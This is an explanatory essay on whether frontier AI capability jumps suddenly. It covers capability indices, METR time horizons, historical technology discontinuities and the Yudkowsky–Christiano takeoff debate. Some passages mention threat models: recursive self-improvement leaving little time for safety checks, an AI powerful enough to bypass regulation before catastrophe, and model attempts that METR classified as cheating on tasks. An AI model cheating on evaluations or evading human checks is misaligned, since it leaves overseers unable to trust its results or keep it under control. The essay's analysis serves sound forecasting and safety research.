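# Are sudden jumps in frontier AI capability likely? Evidence from past technologies, recent models and biotechnology

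## What counts as a jump in AI capability, and how it is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. At present they are large language models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A new one appears every few months and usually does better than its predecessors on tests of coding, mathematics, science and other skills. People disagree about whether capability follows trends that can be extended to predict later models, or moves in sudden jumps, where a new model may have abilities that nobody had reason to expect from earlier ones.

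The disagreement matters mainly because of warning. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise governments to choose observable triggers in advance, such as the first AI system to finish a multiweek software project on its own, and to revise their plans when one occurs. A trigger like this helps only if some time passes between it and the capability that the government fears. Gradual progress supplies that time, whereas a jump could carry a model past both points in a single release. Speed can also cause trouble without any jump. As AI takes over more of the work of building its successors, Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out, each new model leaves less time to check that it is safe before it helps to build the next. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,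 the process in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.)

### Jumps, trend breaks and thresholds

A discontinuity, or jump, is a sudden advance that would have taken much longer at the earlier rate of progress. Its size is the number of months or years by which it is ahead of the earlier trend. For example, a model released in March with the ability that the trend predicted for December is nine months ahead.

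A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, whereas a jump raises the level of capability and leaves the rate unchanged. One new model is not enough to tell them apart, and an incomplete list of models can mislead. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's record looks like a lasting acceleration when its unreleased models are included, and those models do not fit a single jump. Someone who counted only the company's public models could argue that there was one jump at Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, and that the rate was otherwise unchanged.

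Progress can also be fast but continuous. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year while staying on the same exponential curve throughout. Someone who measured it only once a year might well call the increase a jump.

A threshold effect is a large change in results that comes from a small, smooth change in the underlying quantity. A student whose arithmetic improves slightly every week may fail a test for months and then pass it. Crossing a threshold can still have real consequences, since a program that almost works is often useless. A forecaster who had followed the underlying quantity and knew where the threshold lay could have predicted the change, though locating the threshold is often the harder part.

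The researcher Paul Christiano expects AI progress to be fast but continuous, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects a jump near human-level ability. Others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, doubt that we can learn much about general intelligence from the recent charts.

### How a capability index works

All of these definitions need some quantity to plot against time. The most obvious is the score on a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark tends to reach saturation within one to three years, which means that models score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. A very hard benchmark can't tell models apart either, because they all score about zero. Mixing easy and hard questions doesn't easily solve the problem. *A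 benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, but varying their difficulty widely to cover a broader range leaves few questions at each level, so the result is noisy.

A capability index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score per model. The main one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. It uses a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around educational testing:

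chance of success = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates test-takers just below its difficulty from those just above. With a = 1, the chance of success is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. With a = 3, the chance is already 95% at one unit above.

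*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so the left-hand side becomes a model's expected score. A computer starts with neutral guesses for the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This method works because different models were tested on some of the same benchmarks. If one model was tested on an old benchmark and an intermediate one, and a later model on the intermediate one and a new one, the shared benchmark links the two models.

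The fit determines only relative positions. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Epoch AI sets the public scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it. The formula contains no dates, which is an advantage for studying jumps because it doesn't assume that scores rise in a straight line over the years.

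The two anchor models also illustrate a threshold effect. Between them, in Epoch AI's data, the score rose from 7% to 87% on mock problems for the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and from 1% to 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. If ability had risen between the two models in four equal steps of five points on the index, a curve of the above form through the two AIME scores would give roughly 7%, 19%, 41%, 69% and 87%. The third step would add more than twice as many percentage points as the first. Someone who watched only the AIME scores would see a surge in the middle that the index would not show.

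A single number hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its index score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A model could therefore improve sharply in one field and move the general index very little.

### Time horizons and saturation

Index points have no meaning on their own. The other common measure, the time horizon, is expressed in units of time, which anyone can understand, but Epoch AI's staff note in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that the time horizon covers a narrower range of skills than the index. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at the nonprofit evaluator METR, defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Claude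 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts, though for some tasks it uses estimates instead. The AI model attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to human working time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is in effect the same formula as the index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

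A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as how long the model works. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter but has followed a very similar trend.

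Equal multiples of a time horizon also do not represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose time horizon jumps within this range may have improved only slightly, in which case the jump is a threshold effect of the measure.

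Saturation makes the most capable models hard to measure. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and too few remained to set an upper limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate the interval spans about sixteen months of progress. A real jump equal to six months of progress could therefore go undetected, and measurement error could look like a jump of that size.

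METR came to consider measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much less well on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

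### A worked example

Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year, and a new leading model appears every three months. The trend then predicts a gain of 3 points per release. If one release adds 9 points, it gains 6 more than expected. At 12 points a year, those 6 points put the model six months ahead of trend. The table shows how this result changes when one input changes.

| Case | Yearly trend | Expected gain | Observed gain | Months ahead |
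|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Previous leader came out six months ago | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Previous leader came out nine months ago | 12 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Index leaves out coding, the new model's best subject | 12 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Other benchmarks give a steeper past trend | 18 | 4.5 | 9 | 3 |

The interval between releases matters because ordinary progress accumulates during a long gap and then appears all at once. Frequent releases can instead divide a large gain into smaller ones. If the developer had released three versions a month apart, each adding 3 points, each would have been only two months ahead, though the score at the end of the quarter would have been the same. Error in the scores also matters. If each of the two scores in the original example could be wrong by 2 points, the release might be anywhere from two to ten months ahead.

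Whether the 9-point gain counts as a jump depends on later releases. If they add 3 points each, it was a jump. If they each add 9, the trend has broken and the new rate is 36 points a year. If the next two add nothing, the index is back on its old trend and the model was just early. The difference matters to someone who has set a trigger 12 points below a dangerous level. The old trend gives them a year of warning and the new one gives four months. A 9-point jump from exactly the trigger level immediately cuts the year to three months.

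Changing the set of tasks can change the measured trend even when the models stay the same. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Marcus notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which stood out on METR's chart, was not far off trend on the broader ECI. Scoring rules can matter even more. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts it classified as cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that by October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which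 suggests a horizon of only a few hours for such work.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection, that no scale of ability has natural units and that the spacing of the ECI, like that of IQ, comes from modelling assumptions. Expressing jumps as months of progress at the trend rate removes part of the problem. Doubling every score would double both the jump and the trend, so a six-month jump would still be a six-month jump. This does not help if the scale stretches at the top, where the newest models and the least-tested benchmarks are. A jump there is credible only when several measures built in different ways show it.

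### The claim about biotechnology

General indices can hide a field that lags, and some people think that biotechnology is such a field. Their claim has three parts:

1. AI is weaker at biotechnology than at other technical skills.
2. The data needed to learn biotechnology do not exist.
3. AI therefore cannot acquire the skill quickly.

Showing that AI is weaker in one field than in another requires a common yardstick, such as the performance of human experts, because scores of 40% in biology and 70% in coding may reflect only the difficulty of the two tests. Some unevenness is to be expected. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A gap in level can also amount to a short delay. If horizons double every four months, a field where they are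 a quarter as long is eight months behind.

The result also depends on which skill the test measures. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the single score into four and puts current models above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, with the caveat that this arguably reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Physical experiments in a wet lab depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

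The claim about data is strongest for that kind of know-how. It is less obvious for skills whose data are already in public databases, such as reading protein or DNA sequences. Even where data are missing, slow progress follows only if new data are slow to produce and skills learned elsewhere do not carry over. A field held back by one missing ingredient may be a likely place for a jump, because much of the delayed progress could arrive together once somebody supplies it.

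## How often past technologies jumped

Older technologies give a rough idea of how often sudden jumps occur, and their progress is usually regular. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) generalizes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the general version, the cost of each technology falls by its own roughly constant percentage each year. Actual costs vary randomly around this trend, so small surprises are normal.

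Rare exceptions could still matter a great deal. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, spent several years looking for them. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an overview by one of the researchers, gives the total once as 37 and once as 38.

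The researchers looked for trends that might contain abrupt changes instead of sampling trends at random. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website and searching for images of steep graphs. They then looked for historical data related to each suggestion, but had not finished with about fifty of them. They left out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because anyone can find a jump by inventing a strange enough measure.

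The researchers measured a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years it actually took. For example, a gain that would have taken 100 years but arrived after five was a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, they used logarithms to calculate this. They generally kept extrapolating the old trend after one surprising data point, and started a new, faster trend after two in a row.

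A jump of 10 to 100 years counted as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large. A jump was "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. This condition excludes many apparent jumps. For example, the series for book production has one data point every fifty or hundred years, so a new point can easily be a century away from anyone's best guess.

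Ten events produced large robust jumps. Another 53 produced smaller or less robust jumps, including five that were robust but moderate in size. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large robust jump.

| Event | Date | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
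| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
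| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace expects the broad outlines to survive further checking and would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three entries. The sizes of individual jumps are much less certain. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and the estimate that it was 400 years early assumes that ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. The warships that the researchers used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

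### The telegraph, nuclear weapons and penicillin

Before August 1858, the fastest way to send a message between London and New York was by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic cable failed after about six weeks, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates that it was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. The figure is so large partly because ships had gained speed slowly, and the slower the past progress, the more years of it a given gain represents.

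The result also depends on the length of the message, which the researchers set somewhat arbitrarily at 140 characters. The cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. At that rate, 140 characters, or about 25 words, would take four hours, which put the cable two thousand years ahead of the previous trend. A text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was no improvement for messages that long.

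Limiting the measure to the Atlantic had an effect too, because it ignored the faster systems that people already used on land. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) takes a broader measure, the amount of information a link can carry multiplied by the distance, and finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. (The page has carried a notice of uncorrected errors since 2023, though the group thinks the conclusion is probably unaffected.)

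Explosives can be compared by the weight of TNT that would do the same work as one unit of the explosive. On this measure, chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 in a thousand years, doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons scored about 4,500. On these rounded figures, that is an increase of about eleven doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend. Unlike the Great Eastern's jump, this one remains under any reasonable choice of curve.

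The jump from conventional explosives to nuclear weapons nearly disappears when measured by explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of developing the bomb is spread over the first nine. This comparison somewhat favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares the cost per death of bombing raids. It concludes that nuclear weapons were competitive with firebombing during the war, even with development costs included, and about ten times cheaper by 1950.

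AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers one possible explanation: progress is smoothest on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. That may well be right, but people who track only those measures can still miss a jump. A government that had followed only the price of explosives would not have expected a single aircraft to destroy a city.

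Penicillin, by contrast, was a famous breakthrough with no large jump in the statistics. American deaths from syphilis fell steeply in the 1940s, but AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in the death rate between 1916 and 2015. The largest departure from trend equaled five years of progress and came in about 1940, when the United States had almost no penicillin. In June 1942 the country still had only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients.

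Death counts are slow to show how well a drug works. Peterman and Kidd report in *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015* that before penicillin, syphilis killed 10% of patients within 40 years, so curing patients in 1944 prevented some deaths that would have occurred decades later. But cure rates do not show an obvious jump either. Doctors had reported success in over 90% of patients who completed the earlier treatment with arsenic and bismuth, compared with about 85% for penicillin in 1944, although the two figures may be based on different definitions of success.

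Penicillin's great advantage over the older syphilis treatment was that patients could tolerate it. The older treatment took about a year and was sometimes fatal, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it. An improvement of similar importance had come as recently as 1910, when the arsenic drug Salvarsan replaced mercury. When progress is already fast, even a very large improvement may equal only a few years of progress at the earlier rate.

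### What produced the jumps

Two of the ten events came from new physics. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, which AI Impacts considers the main reason for the size of the jump in explosive power. A physicist could have estimated the gain in advance by comparing the mass of uranium with that of its fission products, but charts of earlier explosives showed no sign of it. The other event involved superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but a new class of ceramics reached that temperature in 1986 and passed 90 kelvin a year later.

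The bomb was also the product of a single project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace adds that scientists realized a bomb was possible only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Yudkowsky has compared AI to a nuclear pile, which goes from almost inert to highly reactive as people add material. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this jump in reactivity is different from the jump in the power of weapons, so the historical record of explosives does not support the comparison.

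Several jumps required only somebody willing to pay for an extreme object, not a scientific discovery. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Germany seems to have built it to frighten civilians, and engineers could perhaps have built something similar years earlier if anyone had wanted it. Such cases help explain why jumps were most common in features, such as size, that are only loosely related to a product's purpose. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including moderate and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends.

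The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because of a threshold effect. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed that record-holding liners reached in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of ships. But early aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and their speed rose for sixteen years before they had enough range to cross. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

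The same logic applies more strictly to the first intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it begins that phase at about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft of the 1950s. Anyone who had plotted rocket speeds instead of ocean-crossing records could have predicted the jump and its approximate size.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery of ceramic superconductors and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect fast progress to continue, but it may not. The height of the pyramids rose from 62.5 to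 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Two base rates

On average, large robust jumps occurred at a rate of 0.1% per trend per year and supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for abrupt cases. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *Added techprior database* (2020) by starting from a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind, 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology. Sempere judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, whether each had seen a discontinuity, and answered yes for 19, perhaps for 13 and probably not for 18. Sempere classed the jumps as big in 12 of the 50 technologies (24%), including aviation, printing, radar, transistors and PCR, a method of copying DNA.

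This 24% is close to the 32% from AI Impacts largely by coincidence. The AI Impacts figure is the share of suspicious-looking measures that passed a demanding numerical test, while Sempere's is the share of ordinary technologies that passed a much looser test, which required neither data nor a minimum number of years. Choosing suspicious cases raises a base rate and a stricter test lowers it, so the two differences partly cancel out.

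Whether printing counts as a sudden jump depends on the test used. Sempere counts it as a big one. AI Impacts found that book prices fell sharply after the press was invented, but did not call the jump robust because prices seem to have fallen by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The press had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production, which went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43.

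Sempere and AI Impacts also counted different units. Sempere counted whole technologies, so a jump in any one of aviation's measures, such as speed, range, altitude, cost or safety, could put aviation among the twelve. AI Impacts counted each measure separately.

AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, including seven that Sempere had classed as plausible big jumps. Its measurements confirmed three of the seven. If the same proportion held for all twelve plausible big jumps, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have a large robust jump somewhere in their history. Sempere guessed four, then raised the estimate for AI to about 30% based on personal judgement. Seven cases are too few for a precise rate, but 10% seems a better starting point than 32% for a technology that wasn't selected for abrupt progress.

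### Small steps in electronic components

Both counts look for dramatic events. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026) examined ordinary products and found that smaller advances also tend to be uneven. (Punctuated equilibrium is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability between short bursts of change.) The study used about 1.74 million records from the catalogues of two distributors of electronic parts. It first followed 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. It defined the frontier for each capability as the level that the best 1% of a year's products reached, or the previous frontier if that was higher. A rise of more than about 26% between observations counted as a substantial advance.

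Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 (78%) lasted a single observed year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% across a wide range of thresholds. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the initial gain made up 79% of the total improvement on average.

Part of this pattern comes from the method. A three-year period that must begin with a large gain tends to have most of its progress at the start, even if yearly gains vary at random. When some years have too little data, several small gains can also look like one large gain. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they have not compared their results with a model of smooth progress, which would show how much unevenness is left after accounting for these effects. Catalogues also record what companies chose to sell, so a jump at a product launch may reflect several years of laboratory work.

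The paper then tried to predict the advances, using 204 capabilities and test years from 2005 to 2023. A simple model used four facts about the frontier's history, including how fast it had recently moved and how long ago it had last advanced. A richer model added twenty indicators, such as the number of competing manufacturers and the movement of typical products. The added indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. In 40 cases, the richer model put the chance of an advance at 30% to 40%. An advance followed in 10% of them, slightly less than the 11% rate for all cases.

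The authors also found no reliable evidence that an advance becomes more likely as time passes, so a long quiet period did not mean that one was due. They suspect that the missing information is economic, such as prices, sales and the cost to customers of switching to a new part, but they had no such data to check this. A forecaster can therefore say that a frontier will probably move in steps, but has little idea when the next step will come.

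### Applying the record to AI

These base rates are hard to apply to AI mainly because of the unit of time. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress, which makes sense for bridges and ships. But METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, even a roughly 2,250-fold improvement, the gain from the best chemical explosive to the first nuclear weapon, would be only four years of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it. But by the electronics study's standard, almost every year of AI progress would be a substantial advance, because a time horizon grows by 26% in about six weeks.

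For the same reason, the two AI trends in the survey are less reassuring than they look. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in chess programs or image recognition. But the best chess program of 2008 was about four years ahead of trend, and AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image recognition competition in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long. A frontier model four years ahead of trend would be a very large jump for anyone preparing for it.

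As with the telegraph, whether progress in AI looks sudden depends on the measure. Someone can find a jump by picking a narrow test, or can usually find continuity by picking a broad average or looking further back for predecessors. Some critics therefore dismiss the whole exercise, arguing that progress can look smooth to the specialists who follow it and still surprise everyone else. European ships grew larger over centuries, for example, but that didn't help people elsewhere who saw only the latest ones arrive. The measurements still have value, but researchers should choose the measure before they see the result, and it should reflect the consequence that people are worried about.

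In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) argues that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, and that rapid improvement follows. The 1858 cable fits this pattern, since eight years passed between its failure and a permanent replacement. The first non-stop transatlantic flight also fits, since it was made in a modified bomber that barely managed the crossing. In both cases the record jumped before most of the practical effects arrived, which gave observers some time to react.

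Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Uranium and plutonium were so scarce, and the war so urgent, that the Manhattan Project had to solve most of the practical problems before its first test. It also worked in secret, so the public learned of the technology only when it was already a usable weapon. AI developers do not face the same scarcity and can build many crude versions before a useful one. But if they keep those versions secret, gradual progress may look like a jump to outsiders.

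## Humans and chimpanzees: the argument for a jump near human-level AI

Base rates from ships and telegraphs are a poor guide to AI if intelligence is unlike other technologies. The main reason to think it is comes from human evolution, and the argument has four steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ modestly. They have the same main parts, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago, which is recent by the standards of evolution.
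2. The two species' power over the world differs enormously. Humans have travelled to the moon, while chimpanzees use sticks and stones as tools.
3. A small gain in general intelligence can therefore bring a huge gain in results.
4. AI may pass through the same range of ability, in which case a modest improvement could take it from unimpressive to overwhelming.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a version of this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that humans have no extra brain region for engineering. The most obvious difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's is that the human brain is three or four times as large. Human ancestors' brains grew gradually, so a chart of their sizes would not have predicted a moon landing. On this argument, capability jumped because gradual brain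 growth crossed a threshold.

In a written debate with Christiano in September 2021, Yudkowsky attributed the effect to the generality of human intelligence. Natural selection rewarded human ancestors for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, but the same brain could later do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which had played no part in its evolution. Yudkowsky infers that some set of mental abilities opens up many fields at once when complete, but is of little use until then. For example, apes cannot drive cars at all, even with ten times the human accident rate.

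Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, so after n rounds the number of neutrons has been multiplied by kⁿ. Suppose a pile of uranium starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 10,000 rounds, practically none are left if k is 0.999, but there are about 22 million if k is 1.001.

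Adding uranium raises k smoothly, and nothing special happens to any individual neutron as k passes one. An hour before the first reactor started up in Chicago in 1942, the pile was almost identical but produced hardly any power. Yudkowsky thinks a dangerous AI could likewise have a close predecessor that gave little warning because it did nothing remarkable.

The comparison shows that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, but not that intelligence has a factor like k, and nobody knows how to measure such a factor. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they don't know what took human ancestors past the threshold or how close AI is to it. They also accept that language and science, even if decisive for humans, may not be thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

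Size alone looks like a weak explanation for a sudden jump in ability. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's models grew from 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to about 1.8 trillion, on an unofficial estimate. That is five or six successive increases, each proportionally as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved a great deal, but none of those increases produced a gap in ability like the one between the two species. However, parameters are not equivalent to neurons, and the models may not yet have been in the range where such a jump would occur.

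### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that the comparison with evolution is misleading because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to produce technology. On this view, chimpanzees are bad at engineering because it never helped their ancestors to reproduce, and a brain of that size could have been much better at it under different selection. A trait that is not being selected for can change very fast when it happens to come with one that is.

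AI developers, by contrast, select directly for usefulness. A slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make, so if it is nearly as valuable, somebody will probably make it first. Christiano therefore expects the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to be something like a mediocre engineer, which companies would already be selling.

AI Impacts raises a further doubt in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Evolution did select for short-term physical and social success, but early humans may not have been unusually far ahead of their relatives in those respects. Much of humans' later success may also have come from groups pooling their discoveries through language rather than from cleverer individuals.

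Yudkowsky replied that none of this explains why the gain was so broad. Evolution adds a few genes at a time, so if humans became capable in so many fields at once, some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must have this effect. AI developers could find a similar change whether or not evolution was selecting for it.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* later criticised Christiano's reply, but its author became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast transition. One response in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that simple and powerful changes to chimpanzees probably existed, since humans did evolve. For AI, the important question is whether developers would overlook such changes.

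The disagreement is therefore about how thoroughly people search for advances. Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear reactor as advances made where few others were investing. Christiano accepts that small fields produce such surprises, but thinks they become rare once a field is a large industry. AI has become a much larger industry since 2021, which favours Christiano's view on this point but does not settle it.

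Two other participants in the 2021 discussions disagreed about whether historical base rates apply to AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, started from a chance of about 5% for a jump and asked what AI has that corresponds to the new physics behind nuclear weapons. Without something like that, he argued, passing a given threshold is no more special than building the first conventional bomb big enough to destroy a football stadium. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans. He argued that this makes the base rate for other technologies irrelevant, just as a customer already in a bookshop has no reason to worry that most shops don't sell books.

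### An economic test and a small bet

Christiano turned the gradual view into a prediction about the world economy. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth of 3% to 4% a year, doubling takes about 20 years. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. If the prediction is right, people will live through several years of extraordinary growth before output first doubles within a year. Christiano thought the fast alternative had about a one-in-three chance.

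The test measures economic output, which depends on adoption as well as ability. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI's economic effects small until an AI was powerful enough to bypass these barriers, so growth might stay near 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe. Christiano also thought a sudden transition was likely if people long refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds. In that case, output would rise abruptly even though AI's ability had improved smoothly.

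This made it hard for Christiano and Yudkowsky to find a bet. Christiano suggested one on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win it only when the world ended. They also discussed revenue from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model. Christiano expected something like annual doubling from a start below $10 million a year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two, and they found no fair way to score how uneven the growth was. Their forecasts differed most about the final stage, so ordinary progress before then is weak evidence about who is right. Christiano complained that a view with so few early predictions should not get credit for past surprises either.

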